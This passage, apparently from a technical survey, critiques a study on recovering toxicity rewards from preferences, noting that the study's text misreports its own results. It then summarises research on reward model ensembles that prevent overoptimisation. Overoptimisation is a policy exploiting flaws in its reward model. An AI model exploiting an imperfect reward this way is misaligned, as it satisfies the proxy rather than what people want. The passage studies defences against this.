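The theorem's second version increases the loss on failures, so fewer reward functions stay below a given loss. Doubling the loss on every pair would have the same effect without adding information. Patel and colleagues also propose dividing the score gap by a smaller temperature. For a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the loss from 0.313 to 0.127, which contradicts the claim in their proof that a smaller temperature always raises the loss.

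The experiments used STARC to measure the distance between the recovered reward and the true toxicity reward, after removing differences in scale and zero point. A lower STARC distance is better. AUC measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of text.

| Method | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, max-margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Standard, max-entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with true toxicity labels, max-margin | 0.904 | 0.669 |
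| Failures found with true toxicity labels, max-entropy | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found from the reward's own margins, max-margin | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failures found from the reward's own margins, max-entropy | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The two failure-aware versions that came closer to the true reward than the standard methods had access to true toxicity labels, which are new information. The versions without extra labels were the furthest from the true reward, although the paper's text describes them as the closest. The reported spread in STARC between runs was also larger for the failure-aware versions (0.007 to 0.037) than for the standard methods (0.002 to 0.003), although the text describes it as smaller.

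The method may still be useful in practice. Retraining a language model on a failure-aware reward lowered its toxicity rate to about 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a standard recovered reward and 4 per cent for the true one. Focusing on difficult pairs can improve a classifier even if it doesn't identify the reward.

In another experiment, Patel and colleagues kept the total number of pairs fixed but raised the share that contrasted a toxic text with a non-toxic one. The recovered rewards came closer to the true reward with every method, which supports collecting better data.

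### Measuring the remaining doubt

Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble can be a sign that a score is unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether accounting for this disagreement improves a policy's performance.

They trained reward models in groups of five on labels from a 7-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for the true reward. The models in each group differed only in random seed. In some experiments they reversed 25 per cent of the labels, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models from the average.

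With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, using the ensemble's lowest score and penalising disagreement between its models each prevented overoptimisation. Averaging the scores did not when the labels were noisy, perhaps because one model's very high score can outweigh the others' lower scores. For reward models with 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final true reward over single models by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

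With reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original policy. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough for them, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Ensembles helped at all three reward model sizes Coste and colleagues tried, from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

All five models in each group started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that varying the pretraining seed makes ensembles more effective, though the models in those ensembles still shared some mistakes.

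Models in an ensemble can also agree only because of how they were trained. Suppose five linear reward models start with small random weights and train only on pairs of a long correct answer and a short wrong one. In each model, the difference between the weights on correctness and length stays at its starting value near zero. All five will therefore score a short correct answer and a long wrong one about equally, even though any difference would be consistent with the data.

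A Bayesian reward model with an exact posterior would stay uncertain about this difference however many rounds of similar pairs it received, which would give developers a more accurate warning. By contrast, the spread s in the Gaussian reward model describes how much people's judgements vary, and it would remain even if developers knew the reward function exactly. Scoring responses cautiously can help with that kind of variation too. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, best-of-n selection worked better with a low quantile of each response's distribution than with higher ones.

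Training a policy on the lowest score from several reward models can sometimes avoid the consequences of an ambiguity without resolving it. Suppose one reward model gives 2 points for correctness and another gives 2 for length. A long correct answer scores 2 under both, while a short correct answer and a long wrong one each score 2 under one model and 0 under the other. The policy will learn to write long correct answers, which are safe under either reward function but needlessly long if people care only about correctness. If it has to choose between the short correct answer and the long wrong one, the lowest score is 0 for both, and only new information about what people prefer can show which is better.
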